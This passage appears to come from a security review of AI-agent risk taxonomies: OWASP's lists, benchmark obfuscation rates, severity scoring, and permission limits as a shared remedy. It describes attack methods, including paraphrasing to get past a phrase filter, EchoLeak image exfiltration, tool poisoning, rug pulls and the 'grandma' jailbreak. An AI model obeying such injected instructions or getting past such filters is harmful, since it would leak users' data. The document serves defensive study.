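The benchmarks and the competition differ most in how often they use obfuscation. Part of this gap comes from ASB, which supplied 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates and used almost no obfuscation. Without ASB, the benchmark rate would be about 9%, still far below the competition's 69%. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a defence can handle disguised instructions.

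It is less clear that every team should prioritize disguised instructions. The competition figures come from one event and count attempts, most of which failed. Obfuscation was as rare in the 13 disclosed incidents as in the benchmarks. Attackers may disguise their text mainly when a filter blocks the plain version, so teams that rely on a filter have the most reason to test disguised text. They should test plain text too, because EchoLeak got past Microsoft's filter with ordinary sentences.

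Categories might also help testers search for new attacks, since testers can try each class in turn instead of making small changes to known attacks. Damianakis and Psounis have begun using PIAtlas this way. In preliminary tests on models including GPT-6 Sol, their software succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks. They have not yet compared it with a search that doesn't use the classes. Doing so would provide direct evidence on whether categories improve testing.

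### Scoring the severity of an attack

A team also needs to compare individual flaws, which is the purpose of severity scores such as CVSS. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested whether existing scoring systems could distinguish among attacks on language models. The test covered 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including jailbreaks, prompt injection and model theft. GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI scored each attack with four systems: CVSS, DREAD, OWASP Risk Rating and SSVC. The researchers averaged the models' answers and reviewed their reasoning.

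The scores varied little between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the criteria in these scoring systems don't suit attacks on language models. CVSS, for example, rates the effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability, but a jailbreak may produce only forbidden text.

The method could also have reduced the variation, since averaging three answers pulls extreme scores toward the middle. The researchers tested it on nine older vulnerabilities and matched the official database's CVSS answers for seven. But the models may have seen those scores during training, so the test doesn't show that they could score a new attack. The models are also long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

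A more lasting difficulty is that CVSS scores vulnerabilities in particular products, whereas the study scored attack techniques. An indirect prompt injection's severity depends on the product. In a program that can only summarize text, it might just spoil the summary, but in Microsoft 365 Copilot it could expose private data. No single score would be right for both. People often disagree even when using CVSS to score the same ordinary flaw, so adding AI-specific questions may not be enough.

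OWASP has since worked on AIVSS, a scoring system for AI. AI Era's *OWASP* dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026 and describes it as an extension of CVSS 4.0. For agents, a useful extension would have to consider what the agent can access and whether a person approves its actions. Its developers should also test whether different people reach similar scores, since a more detailed system gives scorers more questions to disagree about.

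OWASP's 2026 list already allows for large differences in severity within a category. According to Invicti, Hidden Context Exposure ranges from informational to critical. A leaked prompt might contain only instructions about tone, or a password that gives access to other systems. A team should therefore fix a leaked password before a harmless injection, even though Prompt Injection ranks seven places higher.

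### Checklists and the work they create

Buyers, testers and auditors can use a short list even if its order is imperfect. A buyer can ask two suppliers how they handle the same ten risks, and an auditor can see which risks a company has ignored. Citadelo offers security tests based on the OWASP list. OWASP keeps a directory of security products, with separate views for generative AI, agents and testing.

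A recognized name can also help a team get funding. Mend.io describes resource exhaustion as "a line item people can see on an invoice", and a manager can now point to it as the sixth risk on OWASP's list. Readers downloaded the list more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to OWASP (2026), which shows clear interest but not that anyone made a better decision.

Surveys that ask practitioners how they use the AI lists are hard to find. The survey of 271 practitioners concerned how companies use AI and whether researchers' assumptions about attackers were realistic. A useful survey would ask which fixes a team had made, postponed or cancelled because of a list.

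Checklists can also create false confidence. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) built four simulated AI products to see which defences removed which OWASP risks. One had no defences, one had only a filter for suspicious phrases, one had only limits on usage, and the last had both plus other controls. Maiorano ran the same 17 basic attack tests on each, covering five of the ten risks in OWASP's 2025 list.

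The unprotected product produced 40 findings, each a sign of vulnerable behaviour. The phrase filter removed all 12 findings for jailbreaks and all three for leaked system prompts, so a supplier could have reported perfect results in both categories. Maiorano then had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 300 paraphrases of the attacks. The filter's block rate fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for leaked prompts.

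Usage limits held up better against rewording, and reduced the original findings from 40 to six. But the limit on requests per second stopped some tests before they finished, and an attacker could have avoided it by sending requests more slowly. The products were also very simple, so the percentages don't apply to real ones. The experiment still shows why a buyer should ask which defence produced a good result in a category, and whether it works against reworded attacks.

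Reporting results by category was useful in this experiment because a single total would have hidden that the phrase filter did nothing about excessive agency or unbounded consumption. But defenders may mistake a passed test for proof that they are safe from the whole category.

Longer and more numerous lists also take more work to use. Citadelo reports that OWASP's document grew from 46 pages in 2025 to 122 in 2026. Companies that use AI agents are supposed to read the agentic list as well. According to Claw Times, OWASP's report on eight incidents from early 2026 mapped each of them to both lists. In one of the incidents, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies, so advice on securing a company's own chatbot would have been of little use to the victims.

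Mend.io suggests sorting a company's AI systems by what they can do instead of by OWASP list. A team would ask whether each system can use tools, whether it keeps information between sessions, and what it can change. The answers show how much damage an attacker could do and which OWASP list applies. This seems a better starting point for a small team, which has to know what its systems can do before it can protect them. The team can then use the lists to check for risks it has missed.

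### One remedy for many names

Limiting an agent's permissions is a good example of a remedy that many attack names share. Suppose Citadelo's email assistant may read one user's mailbox and write summaries but do nothing else. It can't open files, send messages or contact websites, and the program that displays its summaries doesn't load outside images or links. These limits would stop the theft or misuse associated with six of the names:

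- **Indirect prompt injection:** an email can order the assistant to forward a secret, but the assistant can't send it.
- **LLM Scope Violation:** the EchoLeak method fails because the program won't request the image that carries the data out.
- **Tool poisoning:** a malicious tool description can't make the assistant open the user's private files.
- **Shadowing:** the assistant has no sending tool whose messages an attacker could redirect.
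- **Rug pull:** a tool's owner can change its description but can't give the assistant more permissions.
- **Cryptographic context injection:** the assistant may decrypt the hidden instructions but can't send data to the attacker's website.

The limits don't depend on recognizing the attack text, so they also cover variations that nobody has named. But they don't stop the injection itself, so an attacker could still make the assistant leave an important message out of its summary. The limits also have no effect on the "grandma" jailbreak, which needs only a text reply.

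Iyer and colleagues' grid allows a wider, though rough, count. It has 68 categories in which the attacker makes a model take an action, and four in which indirect injection disrupts a service, for example by triggering expensive tool calls. Permission limits could reduce the harm from all 72, or 14% of the total. They would also help with some of the 35 categories for stealing information, bringing the share to at most 21%. They would do little about the 377 categories (74%) of attacks meant to bypass safety rules.

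But a count of categories doesn't measure harm. Researchers have studied jailbreaks far more than attacks on agents, which makes the share for permission limits look small. Excessive Agency ranks high in both OWASP's vote and incident records, so permission limits may prevent much more than 14% of the damage.

Other defences don't easily replace it. In Maiorano's experiment, neither the phrase filter nor the usage limits removed any of the six Excessive Agency findings. They disappeared only in the product with every defence, which required a login before anyone could see or use its list of tools.

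According to ReversingLabs, the leaders of the OWASP project recommend this shared remedy throughout the list's ten entries, advising teams to limit what can go wrong after someone fools the model. But people who see only the ranking may spend most of their money on filtering inputs, because "Prompt Injection" comes first and describes how the attack gets in. The name "Excessive Agency" is more useful for deciding what to do, because it describes something a developer can reduce.

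Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that he would spend less on hardening a model's inputs and more on limiting what the model can reach. He reasons that a permission can be a fixed rule even though a model's behaviour is unpredictable. An agent with access to only one customer's record can't leak the whole database, however cleverly somebody words the attack.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on limits. He argues that AI systems need enough freedom to find and fix their own security flaws, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it varies each time. He would put more effort into detecting failures quickly and helping the system adapt.

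Maccherone's argument works better against approval steps than against fixed permissions, because a developer can deny an agent the power to delete files without predicting its plan. Fast detection is valuable, but it can't recover a secret that has already reached an attacker. Maccherone is right that limits have drawbacks, though. An assistant that answers email has to be able to send it, so its developers must either ask the user to approve each message or accept that an injection will sometimes make the assistant send one.
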